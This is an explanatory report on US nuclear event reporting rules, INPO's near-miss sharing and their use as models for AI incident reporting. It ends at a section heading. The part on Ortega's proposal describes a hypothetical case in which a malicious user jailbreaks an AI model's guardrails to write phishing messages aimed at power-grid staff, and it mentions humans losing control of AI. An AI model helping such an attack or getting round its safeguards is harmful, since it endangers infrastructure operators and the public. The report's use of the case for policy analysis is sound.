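# Nuclear event reporting as a model for AI incident reporting

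## What US nuclear plants must report to the regulator, and when

US nuclear plants must report a defined set of safety events to the federal government, including many that hurt nobody and released no radiation. People designing incident reporting for AI have cited this system as a model. Whether it is a good one depends on the details of the rules and on how much they rely on features of nuclear power that AI lacks.

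The company licensed to operate a nuclear plant, called the licensee, must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, writes the rules for running them and inspects them. Two sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) contain most of the reporting requirements. Under 10 CFR 50.72, the licensee must telephone the NRC within hours of certain events, a call known as an event notification. Under 10 CFR 50.73, it must send a written Licensee Event Report (LER) within 60 days of discovering an event. Many events require both, and some require only one.

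A *safety function* is a job that plant systems must be able to do to prevent or limit an accident, such as shutting down the reactor or removing the heat its fuel still produces after shutdown. *Technical specifications* are the operating limits in a plant's licence. They cover which equipment must work, how often staff must test it, and how long the plant may run without it. A *near miss* is an event that caused no serious harm but could have if circumstances had been slightly different. A *precursor* is an event that forms part of a possible path to a severe accident. The NRC uses a numerical threshold for precursors, as explained below, but "near miss" is an everyday term without one.

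### The telephone call

In February 1980, after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC began requiring licensees to report 12 types of significant event by phone within one hour. The agency reasoned that timely decisions about public safety depend heavily on how quickly licensees report events, according to its *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, a draft study of later changes. Amendments in 1983, 1992 and 2000 separated emergencies from other events, dropped several categories and divided the rest among three deadlines.

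| Deadline | Main events covered |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The licensee declares an emergency under its emergency plan, or departs from its technical specifications because an emergency demands it |
| 4 hours | Operators begin a shutdown that the technical specifications require; emergency cooling water enters the reactor system, or should have, on a valid signal; the reactor protection system activates while the reactor is critical (sustaining a chain reaction); the licensee issues a news release or notifies another government agency about a health, safety or environmental matter |
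| 8 hours | The plant is in a seriously degraded condition, or in an unanalysed one that significantly degrades safety; other listed safety systems activate on a valid signal; a condition could have prevented a safety function; a contaminated person goes to an outside medical facility; the plant loses major emergency assessment or communication capability |

The licensee must call as soon as practical, so these hours are outer limits. If an event is already over when staff discover it, the time limit runs from the discovery. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for one family of reactors, describes how the calls work. Each control room has a dedicated telephone line to a headquarters operations officer, who has to judge whether the reactor is safe and likely to stay so. The NRC does not activate its incident response programme for the vast majority of calls.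 In a serious emergency, the licensee also switches on a data link that sends readings such as reactor pressure and radiation levels straight to the NRC.

When staff on shift cannot tell whether an event meets the criteria, they generally report it. If engineers later conclude that it did not, the licensee calls back, retracts the notification and explains why. The NRC sets no time limit on retractions. Mistaken reports are therefore easy to correct, which matters because the deadline may arrive before anyone understands what happened.

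### What triggers a written report

The list of events that require an LER is longer, and it is the part of the system most relevant to near misses. Under the rule in force in July 2026 (*Licensee event report system* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations), plants must report any listed event that occurred within three years of its discovery, regardless of the reactor's power level or how minor the component that started the event was.

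The licensee must report completing a shutdown that the technical specifications required, and any operation or condition that they prohibited. There are narrow exceptions, such as when staff missed the date of a routine test but later ran it and found that the equipment could do its job. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (NUREG-1022), its 2013 handbook on both rules, lists no matching duty to telephone the agency about prohibited operation. Such an event may be useful to study even if the NRC does not need to hear about it that night.

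Plants must also report activations of the safety systems named in the rule, which include the reactor protection system, emergency core cooling and emergency diesel generators. The NRC sets lighter reporting duties for invalid activations. For example, if a diesel generator starts because voltage on a safety-related power line has dropped, the activation is valid, but if it starts because a relay broke while the voltage was normal, the activation is invalid. A valid activation is reportable even if everything worked, because something disturbed the plant enough to activate a safety system.

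The broadest requirement is that a licensee report any event or condition that "could have prevented" a system from performing one of four safety functions: shutting down the reactor and keeping it safely shut down, removing residual heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and mitigating the consequences of an accident. The requirement applies even if the function was not needed at the time. A design error that engineers find on paper can qualify, as can a faulty procedure.

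Two further triggers cover a single cause that affects several pieces of equipment. Plants rely on having two or more independent sets of equipment, called trains, that can do the same job. If each of two pumps fails once in every 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If the same badly written maintenance procedure has damaged both, the chance of losing them together could be close to that of losing one. So the licensee must report a single cause that made two independent trains inoperable in one system, or at least one train in each of several systems. It must also report a single cause that could have prevented a safety function for two or more trains in different systems, even where a plant's safety analysis did not treat those trains as independent.

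The remaining triggers include serious degradation of the plant's safety barriers, fires or natural events that posed an actual threat to safety, and radioactive releases above set concentrations. These are the triggers most like a test of harm, but even the release trigger is based on a measured concentration (20 times the applicable limit, averaged over an hour) and doesn't require an injury. Most of the triggers depend on the state of the plant, which a licensee can usually establish without predicting what might have followed.

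### Two cases through the rules

Suppose a pressurised-water reactor is at full power when its protection system shuts it down automatically at 2 a.m. on 1 March. The licensee must call the NRC by 6 a.m. and submit an LER by 30 April. If the shutdown also starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply cooling water when the normal supply is inadequate, that is a separate event with an eight-hour deadline, but one call can cover both. Suppose engineers then trace the shutdown to a faulty sensor, and nothing was wrong with the reactor itself. For many other systems, such an invalid activation would need no prompt call, and the licensee could telephone within 60 days instead of writing an LER. But when a reactor protection system activates while the reactor is critical, the licensee must make the prompt call and submit the LER even if the activation was invalid, unless the shutdown was part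 of a planned sequence.

In the second case, one of two redundant cooling pumps fails, and the other is working and available. The plant can still remove heat, and the rule exempts an individual component failure from the safety-function trigger when redundant equipment in the same system can perform the function. If staff repair the pump promptly, the licensee may not have to file any report.

The technical specifications, however, limit how long the plant may run on one pump, for example to 72 hours. If the repair takes longer and operators begin the required shutdown, they must call the regulator within four hours, and completing the shutdown requires an LER. Staying at power past the limit also requires an LER, because the plant has then operated in a prohibited condition. This applies even if nobody knew the pump was broken. If a test in June shows that it had been broken since April,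 the licensee has 60 days from the discovery to report the weeks of prohibited operation. If the same cause also disabled the second pump, the case becomes a common-cause failure and possibly a loss of safety function, which would require a prompt call.

If the design anticipated a single failure, the plant records it in its own maintenance records and reports it to the regulator only when it lasts too long or has spread. This is a sensible way to limit the number of reports, but it depends on someone having decided beforehand which equipment matters and how long the plant can do without it.

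### What the report contains

An LER opens with a short abstract, followed by a narrative. The eCFR text requires the narrative to be clear enough that someone who knows how commercial nuclear plants are designed, but doesn't know this particular plant, can understand the complete event. It covers the operating conditions before the event, any equipment already out of service that contributed, the sequence of events with dates and approximate times, and how staff discovered each failure. If human performance was a root cause, the licensee must discuss the causes and circumstances.

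For each part that failed, the licensee reports the manufacturer and model number and, if known, how and why the part failed and what effect the failure had. It also identifies components and systems by a standard industry code. These details let an engineer at another plant check whether that plant uses the same part in a similar system.

The licensee must then assess the safety consequences, including what other equipment could have done the same job as the equipment that failed, which in effect shows how much protection remained. The report ends with the corrective actions planned, including any to make a repeat less likely; any earlier similar events at the same plant that the licensee knows of; and the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions. If an event is unusually complex or significant, the NRC can require more information in writing.

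### From single reports to estimates of risk

A group of technical experts at NRC headquarters reviews the reported events for significant weaknesses in design, operation or equipment. If they find a problem, the agency arranges inspections through its regional offices. It may also send a notice to other plants that could have the same weakness. The NRC publishes the reports on its website and can include the most serious cases in an annual report to Congress on "abnormal occurrences". Plants share lessons separately through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body.

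The NRC also measures how near an event came to disaster. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, lists the Accident Sequence Precursor programme among the agency's regulatory programmes. Its analysts start from a probabilistic model of the plant, which traces the combinations of failures that would lead to damage to the reactor core. They enter what actually happened, including the equipment that was out of order, and recalculate. For an event that disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the probability of core damage given that event. For a fault that lay hidden for a while, the calculation is:

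*added probability of core damage = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × duration*

Suppose a plant's normal core damage frequency is one in 100,000 per year, and a broken pump raises it to one in 10,000 per year for 36.5 days, or a tenth of a year. The added probability of core damage is (0.0001 − 0.00001) × 0.1, which is nine in a million. The programme's threshold is one in a million for a precursor and one in a thousand for a *significant* precursor, so this hypothetical fault would be a precursor but not a significant one.

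A significant precursor was discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Boric acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel liner, which held the pressure. A reporting system limited to events that caused harm would not have recorded this one, but under the precursor method it ranked among the most serious in the American record. The method's estimates are only as accurate as the plant models behind them, which draw on failure rates and test data that the industry has gathered over decades.

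### How the NRC enforces the duty

The licensee initially decides whether an event is reportable, so the system needs some check on that judgement. The NRC provides part of that check by stationing resident inspectors at operating plants, where they can walk the site, read the logs and attend meetings. Their presence makes it hard to hide a shutdown or a pump that has been out of service for a week.

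The reporting rules legally bind every operating licensee, and a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information licensees give the NRC to be complete and accurate. Failing to report a reportable event is therefore a violation in itself, however minor the event. The NRC can issue a notice of violation, impose a civil penalty, or order changes to a licence. As a last resort, it can suspend or revoke the licence, which the plant needs to operate.

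The agency also uses such orders outside power plants. In September 2026 it issued one to the US Air Force over a "stuck source event" at an irradiator, a device that exposes objects to radiation, at Kirtland Air Force Base. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) explained that the order turned promises the Air Force had made in mediation into legal requirements, so a later lapse would be a violation. NUREG-1022 describes ways of complying that NRC staff consider acceptable, but only laws, regulations, licences and orders are binding.

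### The dispute over burden

Licensees have long complained that the rules require too many reports on minor events, and the NRC has partly agreed. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) was intended to cut reports on events of "little or no safety significance" and to allow more time for reporting when the agency did not need the information immediately. Most commenters, nearly all of them licensees, supported the aim but disputed the details.

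One dispute was over which degraded components plants had to report. The NRC was dropping a requirement to report any condition outside a plant's design basis, meaning the conditions and limits its designers had to satisfy. It proposed instead that plants report any significantly degraded component whose problem could reasonably affect similar components in the plant. Licensees objected that other triggers would already catch the important cases, that "significantly degraded" was too vague, and that they would have to screen every component failure. The NRC kept the idea but narrowed it to the present rule, which covers a single cause affecting trains in different systems and excludes normal wear and shared dependencies expected from the approved design. The agency estimated that the new trigger would produce fewer reports than the old requirement.

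The other dispute was over who defines a safety system. Until then the rule had covered the activation of "any engineered safety feature", and most commenters wanted to use each plant's own safety analysis to decide which systems those were. The NRC insisted on one list for all plants. It pointed out that some plants did not classify their emergency diesel generators as engineered safety features, although these are highly significant for risk, while most did classify less important equipment such as fuel building ventilation. The NRC had the stronger argument, because its staff were using the reports to estimate equipment reliability, and counts that depend on each company's own labels are hard to compare.

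In another concession, the NRC removed emergency service water systems from the list in the telephone reporting rule, because their activation alone does not indicate the kind of disturbance the agency must evaluate promptly. It kept them in the written reporting rule because the data were needed for reliability estimates.

In 2018, a petitioner went further and asked the NRC to abolish all telephone notifications for non-emergency events. Of the 16 public comments, 11 supported the petition, all from licensees and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Two opposed it, one from a private citizen and the other from a nongovernmental organisation. In 2021, the commissioners told staff to go ahead with a rulemaking, and the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) invited comment on the case for change.

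The plan that followed was more modest than the petition. Staff considered longer deadlines and replacing some calls with written reports, but settled on removing six notification requirements, revising the guidance on two others and allowing notification by means other than telephone. They said they were targeting reports on events that were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt NRC action, or were traceable through other agency processes. The draft NRC analysis estimated that industry would save about $4 million over the whole period studied, in 2023 dollars and before discounting and set-up costs. That is less than $45,000 for each of the more than 90 reactors. The NRC would save about $5 million, while state and local governments that rely on the notifications would bear small costs. On these figures, the six requirements cost little, so the case for dropping them depends mostly on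 whether anyone uses the information.

The NRC has since folded the notification changes into a general revision of reactor licensing and oversight, in response to Executive Order 14300, a presidential order to reform the agency. This moved the due date for the final rule from February 2028 to 23 November 2026, according to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule from February. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists updated requirements for non-emergency reports and less routine reporting and recordkeeping among the combined proposal's aims. In a letter of 18 September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned the speed and breadth of the wider programme. It counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations and asked the NRC to justify each material change, though it was particularly concerned about radiation protection.

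The combined proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 24 September 2026, more than four months behind the February schedule. The comment period ran to 9 November, two weeks before the planned date for a final rule. Until a final rule takes effect, licensees must still make the existing one-, four- and eight-hour calls.

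## How the nuclear industry shares near misses through INPO

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant lost the water that its steam generators need to draw heat from the reactor. Pressure rose in the cooling system and a relief valve opened as designed, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor that day. The event began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident would 18 months later, according to the editor's note to Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

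Operators at both plants misjudged how much water the reactor held because they relied on the level reading from the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. When the leak is at the top of that tank, the level can rise while the reactor is losing water. The operators had learned to avoid overfilling the pressuriser, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

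Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, and staff closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. At Three Mile Island, the leak continued for more than two hours. Operators cut the emergency water flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the falling water level exposed much of the core. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

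### Who knew about the 1977 event

The NRC, the owner of Davis-Besse, and Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), which designed the reactors at both plants, all analysed the event. Bert Dunn, a manager at B&W, understood the danger. His memo *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (1978) warned colleagues that operators had to keep the emergency pumps at full flow until the pumps could fully compensate for the reactor's heat. Dunn thought the same event at full power could well have exposed the core.

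This warning "fell between the cracks" at B&W, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, which judged that heeding it could have prevented the accident. The commission also found that relief valves had stuck open at B&W plants nine times before Three Mile Island, and that B&W had not informed its customers. When an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, raised a similar concern in April 1978, B&W took nine months to reply and never alerted the other plants. In late 1979 the NRC investigated whether B&W had broken the federal rule requiring nuclear suppliers to report safety defects (NRC, *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*, 1979).

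The NRC had not passed on the lesson either, although one of its officials had pointed out the risk of operator error in January 1978. Joseph Callan's *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities* (1998) traced the weakness to a 1975 reorganisation that dismantled the agency's office for evaluating event reports. Reports kept arriving, but there were more than staff could evaluate, and the reporting requirements varied from plant to plant and didn't separate significant events from trivial ones. In 1978 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no systematic programme for learning from event reports. The commissioners asked for a briefing in February 1979, but the accident happened before staff could give it. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, concluded that the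 NRC had known of many of the underlying deficiencies for some time.

Even a clear warning might not have reached the people who needed it at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission found that the analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no screening instructions. They sometimes took months to send a summary to the right person, and the training department often took several more months to read it. The department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

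Reporting an event, analysing it and getting other plants to act on it are separate tasks. The 1977 event was reported well enough for the NRC and the manufacturer to investigate, and individual engineers analysed it correctly. But nobody made sure that operators at other plants learned to leave the pumps running. Requiring more reports would probably have helped little, since the NRC already had more than it could use.

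### The NRC's data office

In July 1979 the NRC's commissioners approved an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data (AEOD), and an interim version opened that October, according to the agency's *Task I.E*. The office was independent of those that licensed and inspected plants. Its staff looked for safety problems across all the plants and recommended action to the rest of the agency. The commissioners also told the other offices to keep their own analysts, deliberately duplicating some of the work.

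The office lasted about two decades. In 1998 Callan, then the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed dividing its work among other offices, mainly the research office, to save about ten full-time posts. He argued that reporting rules and inspections had improved, and that INPO now provided a "strong, credible, and independent capability" to evaluate events. The NRC dissolved the office soon afterwards, partly because the industry had its own analysts at INPO. The political climate may also have contributed, since The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a Republican Congress targeting nuclear regulation in the 1990s.

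### How SEE-IN works

Utilities founded INPO as a nonprofit membership organisation in December 1979, and some proposals on AI now use it as a model. It inspects its members' plants, accredits their training programmes and analyses events. Its Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) was meant to take on all three tasks that had been scattered across the industry before the Three Mile Island accident. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) describes how the network worked in its early years.

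INPO's main source was the licensee event reports (LERs) that plants already had to file with the NRC, about 4,900 of them in 1981. Utilities mailed copies to INPO and the NRC at the same time, so INPO did not have to wait for the agency to process them. INPO also used manufacturers' bulletins, foreign reports and a computer messaging system called Nuclear Notepad, where it asked utilities to post important events promptly. If a utility didn't post one, INPO telephoned the utility's designated contact. If the utility still declined, INPO asked for permission to post a preliminary notice itself.

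An experienced engineer then sorted each event into one of three classes: significant, conditionally significant or not significant. The criteria had little to do with the harm done. An event was significant if, for example:

- two or more failures had a common cause;
- the plant behaved in a markedly different way from what staff would expect;
- the event could have been a greater threat under different plant conditions;
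- staff made errors because they fundamentally misunderstood how the plant worked.

The 1977 event at Davis-Besse would have met at least the last two criteria. INPO normally did not consider the failure of one component in a redundant system significant, much as under the NRC's rules. If the first reviewer dismissed an LER, a second one screened it independently, and INPO closed the file only if both agreed. Conditionally significant events went back for more analysis, including a check of whether the same thing had happened elsewhere.

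INPO expected 3–4% of events to reach detailed analysis, or roughly 150 to 200 of the licensee event reports filed in 1981. Its analysts worked with the affected utility and could call on the manufacturer. They also looked for minor events that mattered only because they kept recurring. For a major event, a team would spend two to five days at the plant, collecting records and interviewing staff. INPO then sent out different documents depending on what the screening and analysis found.

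| Document | When INPO issued it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Significant Event Report (SER) | Once screening had identified a significant event | To alert all plants early and invite comments |
| Significant Operating Experience Report (SOER) | After detailed analysis, if plants needed to act | To explain the event and recommend action, with a colour for urgency: red for immediate attention, yellow for prompt, green for normal |
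| Operations and Maintenance Reminder | For some less significant events, outside SEE-IN proper | To pass on points of general interest |

INPO could not prepare a separate report for every plant, so it wrote its recommendations in general terms, and each utility had to work out whether a recommendation applied to its own plants and what to change. During later plant visits, INPO's evaluators checked what the utility had done about each SOER. This follow-up is the main difference between SEE-IN and a mailing list, and nothing like it existed when B&W's engineers wrote their memos.

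The NRC reviewed the programme and endorsed it in a March 1982 letter to all licensees, *Use of INPO See-in Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)*. After the accident, the agency had required every plant to have a procedure for getting outside operating experience to its operators. Screening several thousand reports a year would have needed a large staff at each utility, so the NRC let INPO do the initial screening for everyone. Each utility was still responsible for acting on the recommendations and needed an internal procedure for turning them into changes at the plant.

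INPO has since moved much of this work onto newer systems. When a utility sends in an event today, AI software tags it by keyword to help staff find trends, INPO executive vice president Jeff Place told Susan Gallier in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also collects data on component failures, which feed the risk models described earlier. *Nuclear (Information) Power* (Dave Lochbaum, 2016) reports that researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used ten years of these data to study why emergency diesel generators fail. A single plant has too few generators to produce reliable failure rates.

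### Why companies take part

INPO membership is voluntary, yet every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The main study of the reasons is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Its title describes the basic incentive, which is that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Rees considers INPO a major force behind the industry's safety improvements and a surprising success for self-regulation.

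Part of this shared exposure is a legal obligation under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor.

Shared exposure doesn't fully explain why companies cooperate. It gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, but a company could still skimp on its own plants. INPO therefore needs ways to pressure individual members, and the most distinctive is embarrassment among peers. INPO rates each plant and shares the results with the industry's chief executives, who also sit on its board. A chief executive with a badly rated plant has to face colleagues whose companies could be endangered by that plant.

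Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania shows both the strength and the limits of peer pressure. For years INPO had pressed the plant's owner to improve, without enough effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its senior management was at fault, which led to the departure of both the chairman and the president within months.

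Insurance adds a financial incentive. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers use INPO's standards as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has tied premiums to INPO's ratings. Good performance also partly pays for itself by avoiding emergency shutdowns. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple one costs about $10 million.

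### Candour and secrecy

INPO keeps its plant evaluations and event reports confidential. The usual defence is that staff will describe their own mistakes more frankly if journalists, litigants and regulators' lawyers will not read the reports. INPO voluntarily gave the NRC copies of some reports, which led to a long court case over whether the public could have them too.

A consumer organisation, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports from the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Judge Jackson's 1990 order in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. In August 1992 the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it. The court held that the Act protects any commercial or financial information that a company gives the government voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public, according to the summary in ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project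 v. NRC* (1992). Four of the 11 judges dissented, objecting that such a categorical rule departed from precedent, ignored the character of the particular information and conflicted with the Act's main purpose of disclosure.

Critics also doubt that outsiders should trust a regulator when it relies on documents they can't see. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained that he couldn't cite a single INPO report on operating experience and compared the reports' secrecy to that of nuclear launch codes. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quoted an NRC official's 1987 view that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself."

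INPO's secrecy is much easier to defend because the NRC publishes licensee event reports. The public can usually learn from these that an event happened and what the company thinks caused it. But outsiders can't see INPO's opinion of how well each plant is run, or whether the plant carried out INPO's recommendations. This is a loss, because failure to act on known lessons is the problem INPO was meant to solve.

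### The record

People usually credit INPO with large improvements in how US reactors run. Around 1980, the reactors produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced at continuous full power, and since the early 2000s they have produced about 90%. A typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now has fewer than one. Place told Gallier that just under 70% of the stations INPO monitors need only its lowest level of attention, and that the target is 90% by 2030. He also said that the industry had beaten its target every year in a ten-year effort to halve "consequential events", which INPO treats as precursors to more serious ones.

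It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules and inspections, operators gained experience, owners closed some weak plants, and specialist companies bought others. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is also no comparison group. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This evidence is useful, but it bears more directly on reliability than on severe accidents.

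The absence of another Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose 100 reactors each have a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Over 47 years, the expected number of accidents is 0.47, and the chance of none is about 63%. If the reactors were ten times safer, that chance would be about 95%. A clean record is quite likely in both cases, so it can't show which is true, and near misses are a better guide to safety.

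The worst American near miss since 1979 is the corroded reactor lid that inspectors found at Davis-Besse in 2002. The NRC had warned plants about boric acid corrosion in 1988, but staff at Davis-Besse left boric acid deposits on the lid through refuelling shutdowns before 2002. By 2001 the industry also knew that the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor lid were cracking at similar plants, and the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants about inspections. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to keep running until its next refuelling. The NRC accepted a compromise in which FirstEnergy moved the shutdown from 30 March 2002 to 16 February and took some temporary precautions. Inspectors found the corrosion during that shutdown.

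An NRC task force concluded later that year that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to review and follow up relevant operating experience properly. Davis-Besse was an INPO member throughout. Despite two decades of SEE-IN, it had failed to learn from other plants in 2002, much as they had failed to learn from it in 1977. Lochbaum sees this as the general difficulty with operating experience: very few reports describe a new problem, and fixes lose their effect over the years.

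### New reactor companies

INPO's incentives developed among utilities that already owned large, expensive plants. In 2026 they are being tested by start-ups, most of which have never built a reactor. When Camacho reported in April on an Energy Department pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one of the nine participating companies, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said the company could not commit fully to INPO's framework until it knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, an industry consultant and former NRC official, said newcomers were more likely to regard INPO as red tape because they had not seen its benefits.

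Some of this hesitation is reasonable. INPO's methods developed around large conventional reactors, and start-ups have designs to protect from competitors. INPO has been signing nondisclosure agreements with them so that they can talk. But an accident at a start-up's reactor could damage the whole industry, whether or not the company had joined.

The NRC is relying more on INPO. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has defended plans to reduce inspections at power plants by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is more persuasive for the existing utilities, which all belong to INPO, than for companies that may never join. Relying on it carries some risk even for the utilities, because INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom had its full effect only after the NRC shut the plant.

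On 21 July, TerraPower announced that INPO had accepted it as an operating member, the first advanced reactor company to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). TerraPower began building its first plant, in Wyoming, in April and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028. It was already in INPO's supplier programme, so its membership is weak evidence of whether the more reluctant start-ups will follow.

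## AI reporting proposals that draw on nuclear practice

Some proposals for AI incident reporting copy the nuclear industry's legal duty to report to a regulator, and others copy INPO. Miles Brundage and colleagues named nuclear power as a field with mature incident sharing in a 2020 report on trustworthy AI development, but the detailed proposals came in 2025 and 2026.

### Ortega's "national security case"

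*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes the fullest proposal based on the NRC's rules. The proposal applies to frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose ones) after their developers release them to the public. It covers only threats to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or humans losing control of a system.

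Before releasing a system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no national security threat. The case would support this broad claim with narrower ones, each backed by evidence. For example, the developer might claim that the system cannot help a technical user without cybersecurity training to find and exploit software flaws. The evidence could be an experiment in which novices did no better with the system than without it.

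After release, the developer would have to report any event that weakens a claim in the case. It would notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the event. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause with access to the model and its records, and require all relevant developers to change their safety procedures.

Ortega defends this trigger by pointing to incident rules in nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research, which have clear criteria and cover precursors as well as actual harm. The main nuclear example is a 2024 event at Unit 3 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where the secondary containment did not work for eight straight hours. Secondary containment helps keep radioactive material from escaping if the core melts. Nothing suggested that the core would melt, but the plant's owner still had to report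 the event.

The example supports the argument well. The document Ortega cites is an LER whose title describes the event as both a loss of safety function and a condition prohibited by the technical specifications. Nobody had to estimate the chance of a meltdown, because the plant's licence already required the containment to work.

Ortega contrasts this with a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Under this definition, an event counts as a serious AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" at least one of these outcomes:

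- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious violations of human rights, or serious breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment;
- disruption that may exceed a community's ability to cope.

This definition includes near misses, but Ortega finds it too broad for national security and too hard to apply quickly. Suppose a developer learns that someone will use its system to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The staff on call may not include any experts on cyberattacks or water systems, so they may not know whether the attack could plausibly threaten national security.

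The contrast is fair. The main problem with the OECD definition is that AI developers would have to predict events at facilities they don't run, such as a water plant. The NRC's broadest trigger also uses the word "could", covering anything that "could have prevented" a safety function, but nuclear engineers only have to judge whether a system they know well could have done a defined job.

### The power-grid example

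Ortega illustrates the proposal with a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. A malicious user gets an AI model to help write phishing messages aimed at the grid's employees. The developer had conceded in its case that the model could help with cyberattacks, but claimed that the guardrails would withstand attempts to bypass them. The attack weakens that claim, so the developer calls the agency six hours after discovering it, and the agency warns the grid operator.

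Twenty days after the report, the agency begins investigating. It finds that the attacker used a new jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's guardrails. The agency then requires every developer that had overlooked phishing to add it to its national security case. Developers must also test new models against similar jailbreaks, the step that had no equivalent after the 1977 Davis-Besse event.

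The reporting trigger is less reliable than it appears in the example. The developer had not foreseen phishing, so the event was reportable only because the case included a broad claim about guardrails. If the developer had claimed only that the model could not find software flaws, the phishing would not have weakened any claim. The attacker might not have needed a jailbreak, since a convincing phishing message can look like an ordinary office email. Staff would then have to decide whether the guardrails had failed even though nobody had bypassed them.

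Ortega admits that developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, because fewer claims would mean fewer reportable events. One suggested remedy is for the agency to review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would make the reporting duty harder to avoid but less clear, because judging whether an event weakens such a broad claim may be about as hard as judging whether it could plausibly lead to harm.

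Ortega also does not specify how much evidence is needed to weaken a claim. On a strict reading, every successful jailbreak would weaken a claim that guardrails are robust. The agency might then receive more reports than it could evaluate, as the NRC did before Three Mile Island.

The NRC writes the triggers for nuclear event reports, which largely removes the incentive to claim little. Ortega's proposal would give AI developers much of the freedom that the NRC refused licensees in 2000, when it insisted on one list of safety systems for all plants. A proposal closer to the nuclear rules would start with a list of reportable events that applied to every developer, then use the national security case to add events specific to one system.

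### Deadlines and written reports

Ortega also slightly misstates the nuclear deadlines, giving the time limit for notifying the NRC as between 1 and 24 hours, depending on severity. The limits in 10 CFR 50.72, the main reactor rule, are one, four and eight hours, though some other NRC rules allow 24 hours, including one on certain radiation overexposures. The proposed AI deadline of 24 hours is three times the longest limit in the main reactor rule. The extra time is probably reasonable, since a developer may need to consult outside experts and check the event against its case.

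More importantly, Ortega does not require a full written report from the developer, whereas a nuclear licensee must explain the causes and corrective actions in every LER, including those on minor events. The developer would instead send a short description, and the agency would choose which incidents to investigate. A busy agency would probably pass over many precursors, and their causes might never be recorded.

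Ortega also says little about how developers would discover incidents, treating the question as outside the proposal's scope. Nuclear plant operators find many hidden faults through routine tests that their licences require. An AI developer may learn of misuse only if it monitors what users do with its models.

The power to require changes across the industry has good precedent. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the NRC began a research programme that led to new fire safety rules in 1980. But AI developers release several generations of models in five years, so an AI agency would have to act much faster.

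### Proposals modelled on INPO

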